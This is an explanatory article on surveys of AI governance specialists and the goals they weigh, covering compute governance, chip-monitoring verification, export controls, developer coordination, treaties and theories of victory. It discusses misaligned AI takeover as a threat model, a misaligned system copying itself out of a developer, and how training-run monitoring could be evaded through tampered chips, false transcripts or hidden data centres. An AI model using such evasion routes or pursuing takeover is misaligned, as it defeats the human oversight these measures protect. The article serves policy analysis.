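# Surveys of AI governance professionals on intermediate goals and theories of change

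## Intermediate goals, theories of change and why specialists are polled about them

AI governance is the work of shaping the norms, laws, policies and institutions that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Part of the field focuses on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent disempowerment. People working on this mostly share the aim of reducing that risk but disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some want governments to control the chips that AI systems run on. Others prefer safety standards agreed among AI companies, treaties or public campaigning. Since 2019 funders, research groups and event organisers have used surveys, polls and interviews to find out which of these aims specialists favour, and why.

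Much of the argument concerns two kinds of catastrophe. In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems with aims their developers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity. In an AI-enabled human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting, unaccountable power. The technology at issue is usually transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. This definition depends only on impact. Luke Muehlhauser pointed out in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) that even narrow systems could qualify if two nuclear powers automated parts of their command systems and an unintended war followed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by capability, as AI that can do most of the work people do, although each survey words this differently. A person's "timelines" are their estimates of when TAI or AGI will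 arrive.

### From final aim to single project

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* describes an intermediate goal, a term the think tank defined for a questionnaire, as more specific and directly actionable than a high-level aim, but less so than a particular intervention. Such a goal lies between "reduce existential risk from AI", which is too broad to act on, and "fund a prototype that monitors AI chips", which is easy to act on but doesn't on its own include a reason for doing so. The survey gives two examples from global health and development: better or cheaper malaria vaccines, and higher literacy rates in Sub-Saharan Africa.

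| Level | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final aim | The outcome that matters | Reduce existential risk from AI |
| Theory of victory | How humanity as a whole could get there | The United States and China agree to slow AI development |
| Intermediate goal | What has to change first | Make limits on AI training verifiable |
| Project | What someone does with this year's money | Fund a chip-monitoring prototype |

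A theory of victory is a high-level plan for how humanity could manage the arrival of transformative AI with lasting good results. The phrase comes from military strategy. Someone can hold a theory of victory while giving it only a one in ten chance of working, if they think it is the best plan available. The example in the table follows Nick Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures. Marsh's preferred plan is an international agreement to slow development, chiefly between the United States and China. Each side would need to know that the other was not training models beyond the agreed limits, so Marsh recommends a registry of AI chips and research into equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Both proposals belong to compute governance, the rules and monitoring applied to the chips and data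 centres that advanced AI requires. Someone who expects AI companies to settle matters among themselves will start instead with developer coordination, which means agreements or shared practices among those companies, for instance on safety standards or the pace of development.

A theory of change is the causal chain that connects the levels. The term is common in programme evaluation, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation*, a guide for federal evaluators, describes its components. A theory of change starts with a results chain, which runs from activities through outputs to immediate, intermediate and ultimate outcomes. The evaluator then explains why each step should lead to the next by adding the assumptions that must hold, the outside risks that could block the link and, in some cases, the mechanism that makes it work. The evaluator also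 includes wider external factors and any available evidence.

The chip monitor's theory of change depends on four conditions. The device has to detect large training runs without exposing a company's secrets, governments have to require it, rivals have to be unable to hide chips elsewhere, and the limit has to cover the systems that are actually dangerous. If each condition has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Two specialists can agree on every fact about the prototype and still rate the goal very differently because one doubts that a later condition will hold. A belief like this, which would change a person's view of what to do if it changed, is called a crux.

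Specialists have no settled term for the connection between immediate proposals and eventual goals. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists several competing terms and suggests its own, "strategic approach", which combines a set of assumptions with a theory of victory, historical analogies and intermediate goals. Grouping these is useful because people seldom choose an intermediate goal by itself.

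Muehlhauser's main example of a causal chain that worked is the Nunn-Lugar programme. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation, which produced a report on the arsenal by Ash Carter and others. They briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who later that year introduced legislation, drafted with Carter's help, to fund the decommissioning of Soviet stockpiles. By 2013 the programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads, 926 intercontinental missiles and 498 missile sites. These results can be counted, and it is hard to argue that having fewer loose warheads made the world more dangerous. Intermediate goals in AI governance rarely have results that are this easy to count or this hard to call harmful.

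### The missing strategic clarity

Muehlhauser led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. In the 2020 post he wrote that it was difficult to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI if achieved. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, but it might also give the lead to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI progress might help if economic growth makes politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to develop and test safeguards. Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" for such cases, in which a funder does not know whether achieving a goal would be good or bad.

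Sign uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether a goal would do good or harm, can greatly reduce a grant's expected value. Muehlhauser gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing roughly nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. The expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If half of that 60% is actually a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value drops to (0.4 × 100) − (0.3 × 100) = 10 units, or one unit for every $100,000. The grant then costs four times as much per unit of expected benefit, even though its chance of success is still 40%. Open Philanthropy only made grants above a certain expected benefit per dollar, and sign uncertainty often put a goal below that threshold.

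A year later, Muehlhauser wrote more bluntly that, after hundreds of hours of discussion with veterans of the field, he had found very little consensus about which intermediate goals were even net-positive. The veterans also disagreed on more basic questions, such as whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk and which path to catastrophe is most likely. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years before, perhaps because the field had more veterans. Without clear goals, a funder has to rely on the small number of people who share its concerns and can judge each case afresh, instead of paying anyone who could pursue those goals well, whatever their motives. Several people, including Muehlhauser, had tried to clarify matters through research, but he warned that it was very hard to make such work correct, convincing and thorough enough to act on.

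One reader, who had worked on long-term decision-making in government, disputed this in the comments, arguing that hardly anyone had tried. The reader expected a serious attempt to produce lists of plausible goals, scenario exercises, tabletop games and comparisons of options, but had seen very little of this. Researchers at several institutes had also said that no one was doing such policy research. The reader found it fairly easy to name a sound intermediate goal, which was to equip the people with influence over AI to make good decisions when the critical period comes. Muehlhauser answered that a fair amount of work existed in private, but that it usually persuaded only people who already leaned towards its conclusions. Even the goal of better-informed government lacked general support, because some people thought it harmful and others thought it would not matter much.

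Both had a point. Work that stays private cannot be checked or built upon, and the reader was right to want a basic public list of options, though a list does not make people agree. Open Philanthropy later commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey, which asked specialists about 53 candidate goals in late 2022 and gave the lack of strategic clarity as its reason.

The uncertainty has since eased but not disappeared. In April 2023 Muehlhauser published twelve US policy ideas on Open Philanthropy's website that he tentatively expected to help, including security features on advanced chips that could be used to verify compliance with rules. He warned that any of them could still do more harm than good. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) described the same funder as "testing out different theories of change" while experts continue to disagree. Marsh, too, is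 comfortable with only a few specific policies. These do not include export controls on chips, which deny China computing power but also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips make an agreement on training limits harder to verify.

### Who the specialists are

The people who answer these polls include governance researchers, policy staff, funders and field-builders, who recruit and train others. Some polls go instead to community leaders, such as those at the Meta Coordination Forum (MCF, formerly the Leaders Forum), an invitation-only meeting of people who run community-building and field-building organisations in effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good, and many of the surveys come from its organisations. Many people in the movement are longtermists, who believe that improving the long-run future, including the lives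 of people not yet born, is a central moral priority.

Few people specialize in longtermist AI governance. Muehlhauser guessed in 2021 that a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist, and that far fewer had the skills and interest to work on AI governance. He also noted that the vast majority of Open Philanthropy's governance grants had supported people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism at all. Rethink Priorities sought out people it believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, so the people who rated the goals were a narrower group than those who work in the field.

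Members of a much larger profession, who help their employers use AI lawfully and responsibly, are also called AI governance professionals. The IAPP, an association for privacy and data protection staff, offers a certificate called "AI Governance Professional", which its *Certification* page describes as suitable for all industries. In a common example from IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025), these professionals add questions about AI to a company's existing privacy assessments. In IAPP's summary of the survey results, produced with the company Credo AI, 77% of organisations said they were working on AI governance. The surveys of intermediate goals address the other, smaller group.

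### Why anyone asks for their judgment

A health funder can compare districts that received a vaccine with districts that did not. According to the Canadian guide, such a comparison requires a credible comparison group, control over how the programme reaches people, and enough time and money. Existential risk from AI has no comparison group, since there is only one world. The outcome also comes after the decisions that shape it, and if it were bad enough, nobody would be left to learn from it. Specialists therefore cannot have a record of picking intermediate goals that prevented an AI catastrophe.

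Where experiments are impractical, the guide recommends testing the theory of change link by link. If the expected results occurred, the assumptions held and the evaluator has accounted for other influences, it is reasonable to conclude that the programme contributed. This helps with the early links of the chip example, because engineers can test whether the prototype detects a training run and anyone can eventually see whether governments adopt it. The link that justifies the project, from verifiable limits to a lower risk of catastrophe, still cannot be tested this way, so people rely on argument and informed opinion to assess it.

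The reliability of specialist opinion is open to doubt. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions in this domain, and recommends testing strategies against several possible futures. If that is right, averaging the views of a hundred specialists will not yield reliable predictions either. Muehlhauser made a related distinction between consensus and clarity. A funder can be clear enough to act while experts disagree, and experts can agree and be wrong, so a poll, which measures consensus, is only indirect evidence of clarity. Muehlhauser did, however, take the disagreement in this field as a sign that the questions were hard to resolve.

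A survey can also serve more modest purposes without settling who is right. Rethink Priorities hoped that its survey would widen the range of options people consider, help them weigh goals against each other, and direct further study to where it was most needed. A survey can also show a funder, before it commits money, that many colleagues think a goal it favours is harmful.

The evidence comes from strategic analyses, rating surveys, event polls and interviews. A strategic analysis involves no polling. It works backwards from one or more theories of victory to the goals they would require, so readers can inspect the reasoning, but that reasoning comes from only a few people. In a rating survey, many specialists score the same fixed list of goals. The scores are easy to compare but reveal little about the theory of change each respondent had in mind. In an event poll, people at a meeting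 answer a few questions, so the results depend on who was invited. Interviews cover fewer people, which makes them a poor basis for percentages, but they are the best place to look for cruxes because respondents can explain their views.

Question wording matters in all of these surveys. Asking how important an area is overall differs from asking where the next unit of money or labour should go, which is a marginal question. A specialist may consider chip monitoring essential and still send the next million dollars elsewhere because enough people already work on it.

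## How the main candidate goals are meant to reduce risk

Survey designers in this field ask most often about compute governance, developer coordination, international agreements, information security and advocacy. Each goal depends on different people changing their behaviour and is meant to reduce a particular risk.

| Goal | What its supporters do | Whose behaviour has to change | Risk it is meant to lower |
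|---|---|---|---|
| Compute governance | Track chips, restrict sales, monitor large training runs | Chipmakers, data-centre owners, states | Takeover by a system that someone trained without oversight |
| Developer coordination | Agree on tests, outside evaluators or a slower pace | AI companies | Misaligned takeover after a rushed release |
| International agreements | Negotiate limits and inspections | Governments, and through them their companies | Either kind of takeover, where a race between states makes it likelier |
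| Information security | Protect models and research from theft | Developers' staff and suppliers | Human takeover with a stolen model |
| Advocacy | Campaign among voters, customers and employees | Politicians and executives | Whatever the resulting policy addresses |

### Compute governance

Training a leading AI model takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Unlike software, which can spread without a trace, chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a narrow supply chain. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging of AI chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory. A government with influence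 over these firms can count new chips as they leave the factory, follow them to a buyer or block the sale.

If governments know who holds large numbers of chips, nobody can carry out a large training run without some authority knowing. The authority can then require safety tests or forbid the run, so fewer people build dangerous systems hastily or in secret. This oversight also gives the authority more power, which matters to anyone who fears a takeover by people in government.

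Chips that have already left the factory are the weak point. Epoch AI, a research group whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and Epoch AI identified sites holding only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

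Small data centres are hard to find. One with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units resemble those on a supermarket or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. If the owner is deliberately hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They expect the problem to get worse because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. But their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

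### Verifying a training run

Knowing where the chips are doesn't tell an inspector what they are doing. A company needs the same hardware to train a useful model as a criminal needs to train a harmful one, and only the code and data differ. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, offered the first detailed design for telling permitted runs from forbidden ones without making developers reveal their secrets. It has three parts:

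- **On the chip.** At random moments the chip's built-in software pauses the work and copies the part of the model held in memory. It stores a hash of this copy, which is a short fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing it. The timing has to be random, or the owner could swap in a fake model just before each copy.
- **At the data centre.** The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. For every fingerprint, the developer must produce a transcript that would have led to exactly that model. The inspector and developer then check the match together by a method that keeps the contents confidential, and the inspector learns whether the run broke a rule.
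- **In the supply chain.** States track chips from the factory, so that the inspector has a full list of who owns which. The inspector picks chips at random from the list and checks the serial number, the stored fingerprints and any signs of tampering.

To hide a forbidden training run, a developer would need chips missing from the list, a way to tamper with every chip used in the run, or a convincing false training transcript. Shavit assumes that a government with unlimited access to its own chips can defeat their built-in software. Most such attacks leave physical damage, so the design depends on inspectors physically examining some of the chips.

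They don't need to handle all of them. Suppose an owner has C chips, each doing a operations a day, and a forbidden run takes H operations over T days. Each chip takes an average of f snapshots a day. If inspectors visit every Tm days and want a probability p of catching the run, they must sample at least s chips per visit:

s = (Tm / T) × log(1 − p) / log(1 − q), where q = (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

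Here q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating snapshot. Training PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, took about 2.56 × 10²⁴ operations, or 29,600 days on one H100. Finishing within 30 days would take about 987 chips, just under 1% of a stock of 100,000. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips would record at least one during the month, so q is about 0.94%. A 90% chance of catching the run then requires about 245 inspections a month, or 2,980 a year. Strictly, the 90% chance applies only once a run has used twice the permitted amount of computation, because a snapshot from the permitted part isn't incriminating. Inspectors can allow for this by basing their calculation on half the limit they care about.

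The method works best on very large runs. Shavit calculated that, among ten million H100s, inspectors would need 2.43 million checks a year to catch a run the size of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, but only 58 to catch one of 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations. He estimated that catching runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. That estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI's count is already twice that number, so with chips of the same speed the estimate would rise to about 470 inspectors, which would still make for a small agency.

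Shavit left several problems open. Nobody had a reliable test for false transcripts at this scale. Inspectors had no straightforward way to tell AI training from scientific work on the same chips, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of older chips lacked the necessary security features.

Researchers have since proposed many additions, including tamper-proof cameras, sensors that measure a chip's power use and network traffic from outside, repeat runs of declared work, and chips that stop working without a valid licence. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and judged that the available measures could control the chips inside a monitoring system, since inspectors could always cut the power as a last resort, but they found that many details remain unfinished. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature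 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the security of current chips as too limited for remote monitoring. It presents gathering the chips at declared sites as the only feasible option apart from destroying the existing stock. Gathering them makes verification possible sooner but demands much more from the states that sign.

### What export controls do and do not achieve

Export controls are the form of compute governance that governments already use. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). If the controls work, Chinese developers have less computing power and the United States keeps its lead. Existential risk falls only if American developers use that lead to be more careful,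 or if China accepts limits on AI in return for chips. Export controls don't ensure that either will happen, so this is the weakest step in the argument that they reduce existential risk.

The controls also fail to block all Chinese access to the chips. News' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummies, to hide the shipment of the real ones to China. Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they couldn't buy. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the 2023 revision barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but didn't expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that rented time on its chips to a Chinese customer. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access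 to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

US policy has also moved in more than one direction. In January 2026 BIS set out terms for licensing the sale of some advanced chips to China. One condition limits Chinese shipments of a product to half the volume sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). A BIS rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November. Under its main provision, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the site will give a company headquartered in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. Exporters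 also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and must keep records of how data centres check their customers.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. At the speed Shavit assumes for an H100, 750 of them running nonstop could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days and 2.4 × 10²⁵ in a year. The strictest draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A Chinese company could therefore comply with the export rule and still do a training run that the treaty would ban.

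The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The rule's legal basis is open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. Still, the rule is some evidence that compute governance is feasible, because a government has told data centres around the world to find out who ultimately uses their chips. Nobody will check what those customers train, so the rule doesn't test the part of the problem that Shavit's design addresses.

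### Developer coordination

AI companies could reduce risk without waiting for governments by agreeing to test models for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders check the results and delay a release when the results are bad. Ensuring that a company keeps to such standards when its rivals may not is harder than agreeing on what the standards should contain. AI Impacts' *My favorite AI governance research this year so far* (2023) summarises a survey in which Schuett and colleagues at GovAI, a governance research centre, contacted 92 experts in AI companies, universities and civil society and received 51 replies. About 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that leading developers should carry out risk assessments before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and accept third-party audits.

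Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth 10. Each can hold to an agreed pace or race ahead. If both make the same choice, they get 5 each, but a company that races alone gets 9 and leaves 1 for the other. Each company that races also causes both of them an expected loss of 2 from accidents. These numbers are invented, but the structure of the problem is the usual one.

| | B holds | B races |
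|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A races** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A gains 2 by racing whatever B does, getting 7 instead of 5 if B holds and 1 instead of −1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 5 they would each get if both held. The table leaves out the losses to everyone else, which would be far larger in a catastrophe.

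A penalty can change the result if its size multiplied by the chance of detection is more than 2. With a penalty of 5, inspectors would need to catch more than 40% of breaches. Without a penalty, even certain detection makes no difference in a single round.

Detection matters more when the companies meet repeatedly. Suppose each will hold until it learns that the other has raced, and will then race in every later round. A company that breaks the agreement gains 2 in each round until its rival finds out, and loses 4 in each round after that. If the rival finds out after one round, holding is the better choice as long as the chance of a further round is at least one in three. If the rival takes two rounds to find out, the chance must be at least 58%. An evaluator who can report a breach quickly therefore makes cooperation easier, even without fines. Quick reporting doesn't help if one company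 expects to gain a decisive lead before anyone can respond, and many people in the field think advanced AI could give such a lead.

The case for developer coordination can also depend on how dangerous the companies think their own work is. If each racing company caused an expected loss of more than 4 to both companies, instead of 2, each would do better to hold back, whatever the other did, and they would need no agreement. Shavit describes a worse case, in which rivals would all prefer to be more careful but cannot check whether the others are.

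US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise by AI companies to release products more slowly resembles an agreement to restrict output. Shared safety tests are easier to defend, because each company still decides what to sell and when. Companies can also legally join in asking a government to impose the same limit on all of them, which is one reason supporters of a slowdown often turn to legislation.

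In July 2026, the letter "Pacing the Frontier" made the speed of AI development a subject for coordination. In September, companies made commitments on embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer. If these evaluators are free to report a breach, others could learn of it sooner. The White House accord on AI is voluntary, so it doesn't add the legal penalty identified as necessary in the table. These steps show that companies will publicly accept some outside scrutiny, but not whether they would keep their commitments while a rival pulled ahead.

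### International agreements

A government can impose and enforce limits on every developer in its territory, but it may hesitate if it expects another country to race ahead. An international agreement is meant to remove that fear by having states enforce a common limit at home and letting each see that the others are doing the same. Their developers would then have more time for safety work.

Most of the detailed proposals would limit training. Koopmanschap and Barten found four drafts that set a numerical limit. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the two most permissive would ban those above 10²⁷, a thousand times more. Licensing or monitoring would begin well below the ban, in one case for any cluster of more than 16 H100s. The wide range reflects uncertainty about how much computing power a dangerous system needs.

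Each country's own intelligence services, which probably know where the large data centres are, would do part of the verification, and inspectors from a shared body would do the rest. Shavit bases this on the IAEA, which checks compliance with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, much as the same chips can train harmless or dangerous models, so inspectors had to look at how states used the centrifuges. Russia also let American inspectors check its missiles at random under the START treaties, because it received the same assurance in return.

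An AI agreement depends on monitoring chips because little else is visible from outside. Satellites cannot detect code or data, and no government would open all its laboratories to a rival. Monitoring chips can reveal the creation of a large model but helps little in tracking how people use one, since running a finished model takes much less hardware.

The agreements that the United States and China have reached so far don't include limits of this kind. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two countries would begin talks by November on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Describing the agenda on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release, and that they had agreed on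 a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. They promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the chip restrictions that week. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account from the news agency Xinhua, in which Xi called more generally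 for AI to remain under human control.

Neither government could verify the military promise by counting chips, because it concerns how armed forces use AI, not how it is trained. The meetings do show that rivals can discuss AI risk while in dispute over chips, which some sceptics of international agreements doubted. The first step remains the weakest, since neither state has accepted a limit on training. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement of such a limit and what would happen after a violation.

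### Information security

A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who copies them gets months of work without needing the chips that produced it. Shavit acknowledges that a stolen or illegally trained model could spread undetected and run on consumer hardware. Better security at AI developers is meant to keep the most capable models in few hands. The aim is to prevent criminals and hostile governments from using them to seize power, and to keep chip controls at least partly effective. The same protections make it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself out of the company.

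Securing models is difficult because a developer has to stop every serious attempt at theft, including those by foreign intelligence services and its own staff, when a single success is enough. Security also doesn't restrain the developer itself. It is less valuable when the protected models are only slightly ahead of those that anyone can download, because a thief then gains little. Business Standard reports that observers saw Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, as a major step towards closing that gap.

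In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required licences to export the files of certain advanced closed models. The government never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. We can infer little from this about whether good security is achievable, because export licensing and protection against theft are separate problems.

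### Public and corporate advocacy

Advocates try to convince politicians and executives that they can't ignore AI risks. A campaign might inform voters, who then press their representatives for a law, or it might persuade customers and employees to demand safety commitments from a company. Advocacy can support any of the other goals, so its effect on risk is especially hard to predict. The least reliable step is the one from public concern to a particular policy, because campaigners have little control over how a government responds to the attention they create.

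The November chip rule shows how attention can turn into policy, although AI safety campaigners did not write it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it came amid worldwide attention to chip smuggling and predictions of intense scrutiny by Congress. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that the rule took effect without the usual prior public comment period. Officials disagreed about the rule, and BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. The government had long tolerated rentals to Chinese companies but changed course within weeks of a scandal. However, it did so to protect national security against China, and left American developers free to train whatever they liked. The Straits Times notes that Trump had said in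 September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

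## Analyses that derive goals from strategies

Some analysts begin with a whole strategy and work backwards to the goals it requires. For example, whether the American lead over China is worth preserving depends on what the United States would do with it. A plan for Americans to build transformative AI first and then use it to protect everyone else requires the lead, but a smaller lead might be better if the plan requires China to sign a treaty. LawAI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, divides the field's research into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options for dealing with it, and prescriptive work that sets priorities. Deriving goals from a strategy is prescriptive, so any mistake about the problem or the options carries over into the goals.

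### Strategic perspectives

*Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* introduces a draft report based on more than two years of conversations about the field. The draft defines a strategic perspective as a cluster of correlated views. It has the same components as the Institute for Law & AI's "strategic approach": shared assumptions about the technology and its governance, a loose theory of victory, historical analogies, and intermediate goals with the near-term actions that serve them.

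*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares two strategies that fit this pattern well, Strategic Advantage and Global Moratorium. The theories of victory in the table follow that analysis, and the other rows add views that often go with them. Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.

| Part of the perspective | Strategic Advantage | Global Moratorium |
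|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | A race is unavoidable, and developers can solve alignment in time | Alignment may take too long, and states can control chips |
| Theory of victory | The United States or an alliance takes charge of its AI companies, builds aligned TAI first and holds a dominant position | States slow or pause development above a certain level of capability |
| Historical analogy | The Manhattan Project | Nuclear non-proliferation |
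| Intermediate goals | A wider US lead, secure laboratories | Chip tracking, inspections, limits on training |

A person can consistently accept some views in a column and reject others. For example, someone could think a race is unavoidable and still want chip tracking. But people who hold one of these views tend to hold the others, so when two specialists argue about the US lead, their underlying disagreement may be about whether anyone can align a powerful system in time.

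The third strategy, Cooperative Development, avoids centralisation and relies on many aligned systems to defend jointly against misaligned or misused ones. Which of the three strategies looks best depends on how hard alignment is and how soon TAI arrives. If alignment is very hard, the winner of a race probably builds a misaligned system before anyone else, which favours a moratorium. If TAI is only a few years away, diplomats have little time to create the institutions that a moratorium needs. The worst case combines the two, because a moratorium is then least likely to be ready when it is most needed.

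Muehlhauser distinguished strategic clarity from consensus. The draft on strategic perspectives adds coherence, which means that different groups' efforts don't badly interfere with each other. Coherence is easier to achieve than consensus. Funders could support several perspectives at once, each with a clear plan, as long as none badly undermines the others. If the field aims only for coherence, the most attractive goals are those that are necessary under many perspectives and regrettable under few.

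### Endgames and theories of victory

Convergence Analysis starts from the end state. Its researchers want AI governance to aim at existential security, a condition in which AI poses only a negligible existential risk, whether permanently or for as long as people need to plan the future with care. They call such a state an endgame. A theory of victory combines an endgame with a strategy for reaching it, and they propose criteria for each:

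- **The endgame** has to be secure. It also has to preserve optionality, so that humanity can still change course and doesn't lock in a bad or mediocre future.
- **The strategy** has to be plausible, which rules out expecting every company to stop voluntarily and at once. It also has to prescribe action, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier.
- **The combination** has to be robust across different timelines, speeds of progress and levels of technical difficulty. This probably requires a set of conditional plans, with one endgame and strategy for one kind of future and another pair for the next.

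They insist on negligible risk because any steady risk accumulates. At 1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of getting through a century. Their example of a secure endgame has an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. If the risk is constant, an expected 1,000 years corresponds to 0.1% a year, or nearly a 10% chance of catastrophe each century. Few people would call that negligible, so the lower end of their range is too lax for their own definition.

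| Theory of victory | What it offers if it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium: states stop AI development beyond a threshold | Security, with the option of lifting the ban later | Unprecedented coordination and control over computing power |
| AI leviathan: one well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, enforces security | Enforcement that rivals cannot defy | Mistakes in its construction may be permanent |
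| Defensive acceleration: developers and governments favour protective technologies over offensive ones | Defence stays ahead, and no technology is off-limits for good | Companies' incentives point elsewhere, and people often can't tell in advance which technologies are defensive |

Convergence Analysis doesn't choose among these, but it offers a rule for weighing a leviathan against a moratorium. A leviathan isn't worth it if the chance that the first TAI system pursues harmful aims is greater than the chance that a moratorium succeeds without one. This rule can give the wrong answer because it ignores how things go if the moratorium fails. Suppose the first system has a 30% chance of being misaligned and a moratorium has a 20% chance of success. The rule rejects the leviathan, although it would be aligned 70% of the time. If things still go well with probability g after a failed moratorium,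 attempting one leads to a good outcome with probability 0.2 + 0.8g, which exceeds 0.7 only when g is above 62.5%. The danger of permanent mistakes also counts against the leviathan and would lower that threshold.

Early proposals for controlling nuclear weapons illustrate how strategy determines goals. Shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly to disarm any country that would not join a close alliance with it, by war if necessary. An international authority would then have the sole power to make the bombs. Albert Einstein also wanted a central authority, a world government, but he rejected preventive war and hoped that the Soviet bloc would eventually accept an offer of federation. Russell's strategy required an American lead, which lasted only until the first Soviet test in 1949, while Einstein's required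 Soviet consent, which the United States could not get by building more bombs.

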